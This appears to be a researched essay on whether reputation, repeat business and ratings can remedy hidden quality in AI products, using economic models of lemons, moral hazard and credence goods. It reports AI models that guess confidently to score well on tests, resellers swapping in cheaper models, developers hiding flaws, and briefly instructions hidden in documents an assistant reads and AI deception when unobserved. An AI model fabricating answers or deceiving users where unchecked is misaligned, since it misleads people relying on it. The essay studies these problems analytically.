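# Reputation, repeat business and third-party ratings as market remedies for hidden AI quality

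## Hidden quality in AI and the ways buyers might learn of it

Companies and individuals who buy AI systems can see the answers, their tone and whether they seem to work. It is much harder for them to tell how many of the confident answers are false, or what the system would do in untried circumstances. Economists have a well-developed theory of markets with this problem. A hidden quality is a property of an AI system that matters to the buyer but that the buyer cannot observe at purchase or in ordinary use. Several market mechanisms might reveal hidden quality, or make it profitable to provide even if it stays hidden. They include reputation (what buyers believe about a seller's quality based on its past conduct), outside ratings, certificates, warranties and exposure by investigators. People disagree sharply about how well these will work for AI.

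Suppose an accountancy firm with forty staff wants an AI assistant for questions about tax rules. It spends a week trying two products, sold at the same price, on fifty questions whose answers the partners already know. Both answer all fifty correctly and equally fluently. They differ only on questions that go beyond what they learned in training, and the partners did not think to ask any. On those questions, one product (the guesser) makes up a plausible answer, while the other (the abstainer) usually replies "I don't know".

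Suppose the staff ask 1,000 questions a month, of which 100 are of this difficult kind. The guesser answers all 100 and gets 10 right by luck, so it ends the month with 910 right answers and 90 wrong ones. The abstainer declines 90 and gets the other 10 wrong, so it ends with 900 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 90 refusals. The firm doesn't see these totals, only that one product always answers and the other declined 90 times. Unless somebody checks the answers, the guesser looks better after a month of use.

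Those numbers are invented, but real ones can look similar. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so the older one ranks higher if only right answers count. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrong and declined 1%, while the newer model answered 26% wrong and declined 52%. OpenAI blames this kind of scoring for encouraging models to guess. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it declines.

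The split persisted in stronger models. In April 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on its factual test, 57%, but also a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and declined or only partly answered the remaining 6. By the autumn, on an updated version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

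### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer finds out how good they are. Phillip Nelson (1970) separated search goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer judges by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes and wine, respectively, as examples. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may not learn even after using them.

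The word "credence" covers two situations. In one, the buyer does not know what she needs but can see whether the problem was fixed. A driver can tell that her car runs again, for example, but not whether it needed a new gearbox. In the other, quality is hard to judge even after purchase, as with tuna sold as dolphin-safe. The accountancy firm faces both problems, because it does not know whether its work needs the most expensive model and cannot easily tell a false answer about tax from a true one.

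These classes apply to qualities rather than whole products, and an AI assistant has qualities in all of them. Speed is a search quality, since the firm can time the replies during the trial. Accuracy on checkable tasks is an experience quality. If the assistant writes spreadsheet formulas, the staff can see whether the totals reconcile, and within a few weeks they know roughly how often they do. Honesty on questions the staff cannot check is a credence quality, because a made-up rule that no tax inspector disputes looks just like a real one. Conduct in situations not yet met is also a credence quality, and a harder one to judge. The firm might later let the assistant file returns by itself, or a client might hide instructions in a document the assistant reads, and a perfect record of answering questions is not direct evidence of how the assistant would behave in either case.

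The borders between these categories depend on how much work it takes to check an answer. A specialist who spends twenty minutes looking up an answer turns a credence quality into an experience quality for that answer. Checking all 1,000 would take over 330 hours a month, about two full-time staff, which defeats the purpose of buying the assistant. If the firm instead checks twenty of the guesser's answers at random, it has about an 85% chance of finding at least one false one, compared with about 20% for the abstainer. Checking twenty answers takes less than a day and would probably settle the choice, but it would almost never catch a fault that appears once in ten thousand answers.

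A quality's class also affects whether reputation can protect it. Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran ran laboratory markets for experience goods and found that trade worked better when sellers could build up a reputation. Dulleck and colleagues then ran credence markets with 936 participants and found that reputation had little influence. Most of the improvement came from liability, a rule that the seller must deliver a quality good enough for the buyer's need. Buyers knew only their own history with a seller, so the experiment did not test public ratings. However, they could see afterwards whether the treatment had worked, which the accountancy firm often cannot do.

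### Adverse selection

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show what hidden quality can do to a market. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold.

Now suppose that owners know the quality of their own cars and buyers know only the average. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average quality falls to 0.375, which is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the cars on offer have an average quality of *p*/2 and are worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so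 no car sells. The loss is half a unit of value per car. This is called adverse selection, where good sellers leave a market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones.

The same arithmetic can remove the abstainer from the accountancy firm's shortlist. Suppose the firm would pay $40 per user a month for an assistant it knew to be an abstainer and $15 for a known guesser, and that the abstainer costs its vendor $30 to supply while the guesser costs $10. If half the products on the market are abstainers and the firm cannot tell which, it will pay at most $27.50, the average of the two values. The abstainer's vendor loses money at that price, so it leaves the market or lets its product guess. It can stay only if at least 60% of the products on sale are abstainers. If the abstainer cost no more to supply than the guesser, its vendor could sell at the guesser's price and survive.

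The best-known reply to Akerlof also concerns used cars. In a 2015 essay for Cato Unbound, the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok pointed out that the market had not collapsed, since Americans bought 40.5 million used cars in 2012 and 14.5 million new ones. They credit better information. Cars have odometers, a 1986 federal law makes sellers record the mileage at every transfer of title, and services such as CarFax collect those readings along with repair and accident reports. Akerlof partly anticipated this, since his paper ends by listing guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as institutions that counteract the problem.

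It is unclear which measure could serve AI buyers as an odometer serves used-car buyers. Mileage is a single number that is easy to record, illegal to falsify and closely tied to a car's value. A hallucination rate is somewhat similar for factual questions, but it is hard to name a comparable measure of how an assistant will behave once it has new powers.

### Moral hazard

Adverse selection concerns the quality a product already has when it reaches the market. Moral hazard is the seller's temptation to cut quality afterwards, where the buyer cannot see. Adverse selection keeps the abstainer's vendor from ever getting the contract. Under moral hazard, the vendor wins it and then, in the fourth month, starts to run some of the firm's questions through a cheaper model.

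*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on auditing AI services, describes how a provider can answer a fraction of requests with an older or smaller model and bill for the advertised one. Buyers cannot detect the switch from any single response. If the substitute costs $10 per user a month to run and the real model $30, swapping a tenth of the requests saves $2 per user a month. That is a trivial sum for one accountancy firm, but $2.4 million a year for a vendor with 100,000 users.

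There is evidence that some resellers of AI models do not deliver the models they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to well-known models through undocumented routes. The study identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and audited three of them in depth. Of the 24 model connections tested, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a system's responses with those of known models. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% on a medical exam benchmark through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprinting is probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues do not infer that the operators meant to deceive. Their measurements also do not cover the other 14 services.

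*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) starts from the old advice to ask a car mechanic for the replaced part back. It sorts the possible cheating into undertreatment (too little repair), overtreatment (too much) and overcharging (billing for work not done). An AI vendor could do any of these, by sending a hard question to a weak model, selling its most expensive model for trivial work, or billing for computation that never happened. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) therefore treats paid AI services as credence goods, and notes that a growing number of the sellers are small providers with less reputation to lose.

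In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market can keep expert sellers honest if, among other conditions, buyers can either verify what they received or hold the seller to an adequate result. Text from a remote server doesn't come with evidence of what the seller supplied, which audits like API-TAIL try to provide. A test or certificate before purchase can deal with adverse selection, but protecting buyers from moral hazard requires checks that continue after the sale or a seller with something to lose.

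### Flaws the developer conceals and flaws it does not know about

AI only partly fits the assumption made so far that the seller knows more than the buyer. Developers train their systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they too find out what a system does by testing it.

A developer can easily measure how often its assistant guesses, as OpenAI's comparison of its own two models shows. A developer that runs such a test and leaves the result out of its sales material is concealing a flaw. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) note in *When Life Gives You AI*, a study of an experimental market for AI "lemons", that providers generally have an incentive to reveal favourable information and hide the rest. Other flaws are unknown to everyone. For example, nobody may have tested the assistant with a new tax law, a foreign client and permission to file returns together.

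Routinely, neither the buyer nor the provider of an AI service fully knows how well it will work for that buyer. *Cold-Start Pricing of LLM Services under Two-Sided Learning* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a user whose tasks the service will solve with a fixed probability that neither side knows at first. The provider knows the model but not the user's tasks or standards, and the user doesn't know the model. She learns by counting successes, while the provider learns only from whether she buys at the price it posts.

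In that model, users gradually learn a product's quality from experience, provided they can tell a success from a failure. The accountancy firm cannot, so it counts the guesser's 90 false answers as successes, and its estimate of the product's success rate drifts towards 100% when the true rate is 91%. The vendor sees a contented customer who keeps paying, and it is misled too if it has not run its own tests.

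In Akerlof's model, cars still sell when owners know no more about them than buyers do. Owners value each car at the average of 1 and buyers value it at 1.5, so every car can sell at a price in between. Flaws that neither side knows about therefore do not drive good sellers out. Sales grow and the market looks healthy, but buyers bear the losses when the flaws appear. We can therefore learn little about the hidden quality of AI systems from brisk sales.

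The used cars in Akerlof's model have a fixed quality, whereas an AI developer decides how hard to look for faults. Testing costs money, and the developer must then fix, disclose or hide any fault it finds. If buyers cannot see how thorough the testing was, the developer is tempted to do less of it, which is a form of moral hazard. A flaw that was unknown at launch can also become a concealed one a month later, if a manager receives the first internal report and decides to say nothing.

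### The remedies and what each one needs

Concealed flaws can leak because somebody knows about them, while unknown flaws are discovered only when somebody looks for them or they cause harm. Reputation, repeat business and third-party ratings differ in which of these two kinds of flaw they can address and in what else they require.

- Repeat business disciplines a seller that fears losing future sales, an idea that Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler turned into a formal model in 1981. It requires buyers who notice cheating and a price far enough above cost that losing them hurts.
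- Reviews and word of mouth carry one buyer's experience to the next, and are only as good as the reviewers' ability to tell quality from fluency.
- Independent testers can measure what a single buyer cannot, so long as their tests cover the quality in question and customers receive the same model that the testers examined.
- A certificate, often with a seal or "trust mark", lets the buyer rely on someone else's inspection, which helps if the certifier has something to lose by approving a bad product.
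- Warranties and insurance shift the cost of failure to the seller or an insurer, but someone has to prove the failure and its cause, and an insurer needs failures that do not hit all its customers at once.
- Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls), journalists and whistleblowers dig out what a company would rather hide, which means there must be evidence to find and some reward for finding it.

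Optimists expect reputation, repeat business and third-party ratings to reinforce one another, as they did for used cars, because many AI buyers are repeat customers and the large ones can afford to run tests. They think buyers eventually discover poor quality, so a seller with a reputation to protect earns more by selling a good product than by cutting corners.

Sceptics reply that these remedies reward what buyers can see, so competition pushes developers to spend on surface behaviour. They add that the remedies work less well when failures are rare, slow to appear or shared by many users at once, and may entirely miss faults that appear only in more capable systems.

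## The case from repeat business

Optimists about market remedies usually start with repeat business. Most AI vendors hope to sell to the same customers again next month. A vendor whose assistant turns out to be faulty loses those sales, and the customers who relied on it bear much of the damage, so both have a reason to look for faults early.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the broadest form of the argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), an essay against a moratorium on AI research. He expects many organisations to supply many competing AI systems under ordinary law. He thinks the values implicit in a system's actions are roughly those chosen by its makers and customers, who see the results every day and can test the system in unusual situations. When the choices turn out wrong, "it is these organizations and their customers who mostly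 pay the price", which gives both a motive to keep monitoring and testing.

Hanson anticipates the objection that an AI system might deceive people when it can get away with it. He replies that human employees do this too, and that employers respond by testing for deception and watching more closely when circumstances change quickly. He expects the worst failures to resemble managers stealing from a firm's owners, or military coups, which are bad but usually do little harm to the rest of the world. Where outsiders would suffer more than the organisations responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. He also grants that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, but calls such cases rare. He offers no evidence for that claim, which is the one that matters most for hidden quality.

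*If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (Belfield, 2023), an article for the news site Vox, makes the more commercial argument that a company earns nothing from a model it has had to switch off. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, when it began producing racist remarks. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in November 2022, when users found that it made up academic papers. ChatGPT passed 100 million users without OpenAI having to take it down. Belfield credits safety work for much of that success and notes that OpenAI spent six months on such work before releasing GPT-4. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers.

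Belfield's examples show that companies suffer for faults that embarrass them in public. Tay and Galactica failed publicly within days, so they are weaker evidence about faults that an accountancy firm might not notice for a year.

In 2026 a contributor to online debates about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) gave the name "alignment by default market" to the optimistic view that companies competing to sell useful and reliable products will solve alignment as a by-product, without special coordination or regulation. The contributor's rough odds were 15% that ordinary training methods are enough by themselves, 30% that market pressure makes up the difference, 20% that conventional government policy is also needed and succeeds, and 35% that the problem needs something more unusual. The first two add up to a chance of about 45% that alignment is solved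 without government help.

### The price at which honesty pays

None of this explains why a greedy seller would not cheat a customer who cannot see it happen. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing repeat business is enough on its own to prevent cheating. They assumed that no court enforces the seller's promises and that managers do not value honesty for its own sake.

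In a simplified version, the seller charges a price *p* per unit. A good-quality unit costs c_H to supply, and a poor-quality unit costs less, c_L. The discount factor δ is what a dollar earned next period is worth to the seller today, so a patient seller has a δ close to 1. Buyers cannot see quality when they pay, but if the seller cheats, they all know by the next period and never come back.

An honest seller earns p − c_H in every period. A cheat earns p − c_L once and then nothing. Compared with honesty, then, cheating gains c_H − c_L today and gives up p − c_H in every later period. Next period's lost profit is worth δ(p − c_H) today, the one after that δ²(p − c_H), and so on, and the whole series adds up to δ(p − c_H)/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if this loss is at least as large as the gain:

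δ(p − c_H)/(1 − δ) ≥ c_H − c_L

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ)/δ and then adding c_H gives the lowest price at which the seller stays honest:

p ≥ c_H + ((1 − δ)/δ)(c_H − c_L)

Suppose good quality costs $10, poor quality costs $6 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The lowest price at which the seller stays honest is 10 + (0.1/0.9) × 4, or about $10.44. At a price of $12, a seller that cheats gains $4 once and loses $2 in every later period. Those losses are worth $18 today, so the seller earns more by staying honest. At a price of $10, the seller has no future profit to lose, so it cheats even though every buyer will hear about it.

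That last case is Klein and Leffler's main result. Even perfect word of mouth does not protect buyers if competition has driven the price down to cost. Buyers have to pay a quality premium, the part of the price above cost that the seller would lose along with its customers. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money". A suspiciously low price should therefore put buyers off. If a vendor promises the $10 quality for $10.20, a buyer can work out that the vendor would do better to deliver the $6 version.

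The premium has to be larger if cheating saves more or if the seller cares less about the future. A δ of 0.5, which might describe a start-up that needs cash this quarter, raises the lowest honest price to $14. In Klein and Leffler's fuller model, a cheating seller also expands its output to exploit the high price while it lasts. Even so, they calculate that at an interest rate of 5% some honest price exists unless the cheating seller can expand to about twenty times its honest output. A vendor that swaps in a model needing 60% of the computing power could serve about 1.7 times as many customers on the same chips, far below that limit.

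By this calculation, the accountancy firm's problem looks much less serious. The abstainer costs its vendor $30 per user a month, against $10 for the guesser. With δ at 0.9, the vendor has no reason to cheat if the price is at least about $32.20. At $35, switching to the guesser for a month would save the vendor $20 but forfeit future profits worth $45. The firm also benefits at that price, because the product is worth $40 to it.

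### Where the premium goes

A steady profit should attract new sellers, who would normally compete it away by cutting prices. Here they cannot, because buyers distrust any price too low to keep sellers honest. Klein and Leffler thought sellers would instead compete by spending on things that lose their value if the firm's reputation is ruined, such as a logo, an expensive shopfront or advertising. A firm that cheats loses what it spent, which gives it a reason to stay honest.

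Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, pointed out that nothing in the original model forces sellers to spend the profit this way. In their own version, buyers do not know any seller's costs, so a seller that can produce good quality cheaply spends conspicuously to prove that it earns a margin worth protecting. It must spend as much as a fly-by-night rival could make from one round of cheating. In the $10 and $6 example, that is $4.44 for each unit the seller can supply per period, which equals the entire present value of its honest profits at the lowest price that keeps it honest. The spending therefore assures buyers of quality but leaves sellers no richer.

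Klein and Leffler add that production equipment can serve the same purpose as advertising if the firm could not resell it for what it cost. This gives the optimists one of their better arguments about AI. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, spends heavily on training before it sells anything, and has to charge more than the cost of running the model to earn that money back. The margin over running costs then works as a quality premium, even if the developer never intended one. A small reseller that rents access to somebody else's model has almost no sunk costs, so it loses little by cheating and closing down. The "shadow" resellers that failed Zhang and colleagues' fingerprint checks fit that description better than the large developers do.

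### What the calculation takes for granted

Klein and Leffler assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period. This is a strong assumption even for hamburgers, and it fails for the accountancy firm. If the vendor swaps in the guesser, the staff notice only that it refuses less often, so the $45 of future profit is not at risk. The honest price goes up when buyers take longer than one period to learn, as Rasmusen and Perri note, and no price is high enough if buyers never learn.

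The calculation also depends on many future sales. If both sides know when the last sale will be, the seller will cheat on it, so buyers will not pay for quality in it. The seller then has no reason to deliver quality in the sale before it either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first sale. Klein and Leffler show that the arrangement can still work if the end date is uncertain, because buyers may gain on average even though some of them will buy from a firm in its final period.

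Buyers must also know whose product failed. If they cannot tell one firm's output from another's, a firm that cheats keeps the savings while the whole industry shares the damage. A similar problem arises when firms can easily change their names. Cabral's lecture notes, *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (2005), describe a seller that builds up trust, cheats, and returns next period under a new name. In his model, buyers can prevent this by trusting only newcomers that have first spent enough on something like advertising. Changing its name would be very expensive for a well-known AI developer, but a reseller needs only a new web address.

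Products sometimes fail even when nobody has cheated, and AI products fail often. If customers left for good after one wrong answer, no vendor would survive. Cabral shows that a temporary boycott can be enough to keep sellers honest. Suppose good quality costs 40% of what a working product is worth to the buyer, δ is 0.9, an honest product breaks down 5% of the time, and a cheaply made one always breaks down. Buyers then need to stay away for only one period after each failure. Keeping the seller honest this way means it loses some sales through bad luck.

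### Beliefs about what kind of seller it is

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers return to a seller because the price makes honesty profitable, and they punish cheating by leaving. They learn nothing about a seller's character, because all sellers are equally greedy. The arrangement also depends on what people expect. Rasmusen and Perri describe a pessimistic outcome in which buyers assume that every newcomer will cheat, so nobody buys and no seller gets the chance to prove them wrong.

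A separate theory starts from buyers who are unsure what type of seller they face. Some sellers might be careful by nature or unusually good at finding faults, and buyers revise their opinion as evidence comes in. Cabral suggests using "trust" for the expectation that a seller will act a certain way and "reputation" for the belief that a seller is a certain type, although most economists call both reputation.

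The accountancy firm can do this kind of updating if it checks answers. About 99% of the abstainer's responses are free of false statements, compared with 91% of the guesser's. Suppose the firm starts out thinking the two types equally likely and checks twenty responses at random. If it finds no false statements, it should be about 84% confident that it has the abstainer, because the abstainer is over five times as likely as the guesser to produce that result. It would then pay about $36, up from $27.50. If one of the twenty contains a false statement, its confidence falls to about 36% and the price it would pay falls to about $24. The abstainer's vendor needs at least $30, so five clean checks in a row are just enough to keep it in business. The market that adverse selection destroyed in Akerlof's model can recover in this way if somebody checks the answers.

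An ordinary seller, one willing to cheat, can sometimes pass for a careful one. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows how much difference a small doubt about the seller can make, using a chain store that faces one rival in each of its markets. The rivals decide in turn whether to enter, and fighting an entrant costs the store money. In the last market the store has no later rival to deter, so it doesn't fight. Fighting in the market before would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies back to the first market. Kreps and Wilson then supposed that rivals think there is a 10% chance that the store enjoys fighting. In their worked example, even an ordinary store becomes willing to fight early entrants to keep that doubt alive. The rivals know this, and if there are 100 markets, the first 97 rivals stay out.

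Cabral applies the same idea to quality. A seller sells twice and chooses how much effort to put into making the product work. Buyers think there is some chance that the seller is a "good" type whose products always work, and a single failure proves that it is not. If buyers were certain that the seller was ordinary, it would make no effort. An ordinary seller tries harder when buyers think it is more likely to be good, because it has more to lose. For example, if effort *e* costs −e − ln(1 − e), the ordinary seller's product works 24% of the time in the first period when buyers give it a 10% chance of being good, and 41% of the time when they give it a 50% chance.

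Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, generalised the point. A firm has some conduct it would most like to be able to promise in advance. If buyers think there is any chance, however small, that the firm is the kind that always behaves that way, a sufficiently patient firm earns nearly as much as if it could make the promise binding. This holds in every equilibrium, so such a firm cannot get stuck in the outcome where nobody buys. The result relies on buyers observing all past conduct, and Levine and Fudenberg had to modify it for games in which the players do not move at the same time, because an observer may then be unable to tell two different strategies apart. Similarly, customers may be unable for a long time to tell an AI vendor that tests thoroughly from one that skips the tests.

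Reputation can also stop motivating sellers. Cabral considers buyers who fear that a seller is incompetent, rather than hoping that it is exceptionally good. One success shows that the seller is competent, so it has no reason to keep trying. *Quality at Stale Prices* (2025) models a firm whose posted price lags behind its reputation. Buyers eventually learn which type of firm they face, and the ordinary type never supplies good quality after that. Cabral avoids the loss of incentive by assuming that sellers sometimes change type, so buyers never become quite sure. This assumption may fit AI developers, whose staff, owners and models all change quickly.

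*Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) surveys both bodies of theory and identifies four things that determine how well reputation works: how uncertain buyers are about the seller, how fast they learn from results and pass the news on, how much the seller values future business, and how strongly demand responds to reputation. It also discusses experts whose results are hard to classify as good or bad even afterwards. These experts may be tempted to tell buyers what they expect to hear, whether or not it is right. The same temptation could lead a company to sell an AI assistant that answers every tax question with confidence.

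### Do AI customers pay for reliability, or leave without it?

Developers say that customers care about safety and reliability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Fortune (2023) that many of its early customers were businesses that wanted a model that behaved predictably and did not make facts up. In December 2025 his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big business. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the safety-first stance had reassured corporate buyers, but suggested that Dario Amodei's constant talk of danger might be feeding distrust of AI.

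These statements are weak evidence, because a seller can say that its customers value safety whether or not it has supplied any. Customers' spending is more informative. The most widely quoted figures come from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that surveyed over 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies. Anthropic had 32% of the enterprise market by mid-2025, and OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 25%, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Menlo has invested substantially in Anthropic, so it has a stake in the result (TechBriefly, 2025).

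A different sample shows a similar fall for OpenAI but almost no gain for Anthropic. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, reports that OpenAI's share fell from 82.7% in October 2024 to 55.3% in September 2025. Over the same period, Anthropic's share rose from 6.8% to 7.3%, Google's from 0.5% to 13.1%, and the combined share of smaller providers from 10% to 24.3%. If buyers were leaving OpenAI in search of safety, one would expect more of them to have gone to Anthropic, which advertises safety most.

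Losing share is also a mild punishment when the market is growing. Menlo estimated that enterprise spending on language models rose from $3.5 billion in November 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025. Its 2024 survey put OpenAI's share at 34%. If market shares roughly track spending, OpenAI's enterprise revenue grew by about three quarters, from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion, while its share was falling. In Klein and Leffler's model, by contrast, a seller loses all its sales when buyers turn against it.

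The reasons customers give for switching models are more encouraging for the optimists. In that 2024 survey (quoted in Willison, 2024), organisations moving to a new model most often cited security and safety (46%), just ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%). However, "security and safety" could cover the protection of customer data as well as the model's own conduct, and a company can check much of the data protection before it signs. Menlo attributed part of Anthropic's gain to some enterprises switching when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the state of the art, which suggests that they were buying capability.

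Few customers switch providers. In Menlo's 2025 survey, 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider and 23% had done neither. This could mean that repeat business is working, since a vendor that keeps nearly nine in ten customers each year has a long stream of future sales to protect. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers rarely need to leave because the threat alone keeps sellers honest. But the figures would look the same if customers were stuck or could not tell that anything was wrong.

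The earlier numbers give a rough idea of how many customers would have to leave for honesty to pay. At a price of $12, a vendor that cheats gains $4 and loses $18 if every customer leaves, so honesty pays as long as at least 22% of them leave for good. Eleven per cent of customers switch in an ordinary year, but we can't infer from that whether twice as many would leave a vendor they had caught cheating. We can't infer it from market shares either, because they mix departures over quality with departures over price, speed and new features.

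Direct evidence that repeat business protects hidden quality would be a case in which a vendor cut that quality and its customers found out from their own use and left. The shadow resellers come closest to a test, and the result is not reassuring. Academics relied on them in published work, and it took an outside audit to measure how far their models fell short.

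## The case from reviews and word of mouth

Repeat business protects buyers who notice poor quality and leave. Reviews and word of mouth also protect buyers who don't notice it, as long as someone else does and tells them. If one customer in a thousand catches an AI assistant inventing a tax rule and says so publicly, the other 999 can act on the warning, and the vendor could lose many more accounts than one.

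### The end of asymmetric information

In their 2015 Cato Unbound essay "The End of Asymmetric Information", Cowen and Tabarrok argue that cheap sensors, digital records and online ratings are giving buyers and sellers roughly equal knowledge in one market after another. They also argue that much economic regulation addresses problems that have largely gone away.

Cowen and Tabarrok's account of the odometer shows how several sources of information can support each other. A 1972 law made tampering with one a felony. Once sellers also had to record the mileage at every sale, a cheat could no longer wind the reading back past the last recorded figure. Yearly inspections in many states now add more readings. They see a similar change in car repairs. A driver with a Bluetooth connector can read her car's fault codes on her phone. If a mechanic recommends a repair and the phone shows no fault,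 she knows to get a second opinion.

Online ratings do the same for sellers' conduct. Sites such as Yelp and Amazon make it easy to report a bad experience and to read about other people's, and on Uber and Airbnb the two sides rate each other. Cowen and Tabarrok's most striking example is Silk Road, an online market for illegal goods that the FBI eventually shut down. Its users could not sue anyone who cheated them, yet two-way ratings supported millions of dollars of trade, with some buyers paying before delivery and some sellers shipping before payment. But the most common way to cheat on such a market is to never send the goods, which buyers can easily notice.

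The essay also suggests that a company up for sale could open its confidential accounts to the buyer's AI system, which would report only whether the purchase was worthwhile and then lose its memory of the details. In principle, an AI developer could let a customer's system inspect its internal test results on the same terms.

### Replies from Gans and Ely

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied in Cato Unbound's *It's Not the End of Regulation* that odometers still depend on the law. If buyers pay more for low mileage, sellers have more reason to tamper with the reading, and the threat of punishment helps keep it accurate. He also doubted that better information explained the size of the used-car market. Cars had become more durable and people richer over the same period, and both changes would have increased second-hand sales.

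Gans gave the example of a front-loading washing machine that grows mould after years of normal use, a flaw buyers discover too late. He added that whoever owns the monitoring equipment controls the evidence, so a police body camera protects nobody if it can fail when that suits the police. He would rather both sides kept their own records. AI vendors are in a similar position to the police, because a vendor can hold the logs of all its customers' conversations and its own test results, while each customer has at most a copy of its own conversations.

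The economist Jeff Ely argued in Cato Unbound's *Let's Hope Not* that better information can widen the gap between what two parties know. A patient and her insurer learn the same thing about a future disease from a genetic test, but only the insurer has the data to work out what the disease will cost. Likewise, an AI vendor and its customer can both read a transcript, but only the vendor can compare it with millions of others. Ely also pointed out that information is a public good. Once it is released, people who didn't pay for it can use it, so markets produce too little of it, and businesses that do produce it try to sell exclusive access.

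In Cato Unbound's *Symmetric Information Won't Be Perfect*, Cowen and Tabarrok answered that they had predicted equal information, not complete information. Markets can cope with a risk that neither side understands. They said products that fail late are a problem for firms as well as buyers, so they expected more guarantees and rentals. Rolls-Royce, for example, already rents out jet engines by the hour and replaces any that break down. They conceded that cheats manipulate reviews, but thought that if reviews were useless, people would stop reading them and services like Airbnb would close. They also denied wanting to end regulation and said they favour laws that inform buyers, as the mileage law does, so they and Gans differ little on odometers.

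Their answer to Ely is less convincing for AI. They say competition prevents better-informed sellers from profiting much from what they know. Honda, for example, knows far more than its customers about the cost of building a car but earns no great profit from that knowledge. But this works for costs because rivals can undercut Honda without customers having to learn anything. If only Honda knew that its brakes wore out early, customers would not find out from rivals' lower prices.

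### What ratings did on eBay and Yelp

The best evidence that buyers punish bad reviews comes from eBay. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed individual sellers over time and found that a typical seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Over ten weeks, 100 weekly sales would become about 163 at the growth rate and about 43 at the rate of decline, although the decline may not last that long.

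Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first one and did much less damage. In a 2004 version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu explain this with a model in which a seller tries less hard after its first negative rating. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to quit, and just before quitting they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Perhaps the bad ratings drove them out, or perhaps they had already decided to leave and stopped caring, as a seller in Klein and Leffler's model would before its last sale. The 2004 version also describes how sellers with bad records may get around the system by returning under a new identity, and how new sellers can collect favourable ratings by buying things before they sell any.

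In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), Michael Luca of Harvard Business School found that an extra Yelp star raises a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. Good restaurants would attract more customers even without Yelp, but Yelp rounds average ratings to the nearest half star, which let him isolate the effect of the stars. A restaurant averaging 3.24 shows three stars and one averaging 3.26 shows three and a half, although diners like them almost equally. Luca compared restaurants on either side of these thresholds, using state revenue data for Seattle from 2003 to 2009. Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011) reported that the effect came from independent restaurants and that ratings made no difference to chains.

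Big AI developers look more like the chains, since most buyers already have an opinion of them. Reviews may matter more to the small firms that build applications on the developers' models.

Luca finds that when two restaurants of about equal quality fall on either side of a rounding threshold, the one that Yelp rounds up earns more. This shows that stars influence customers, but the method can't test whether stars are accurate. The result weakens Cowen and Tabarrok's argument that people would abandon useless reviews, because customers evidently respond to differences in stars that reflect almost no difference in quality.

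### Who writes reviews and who stays silent

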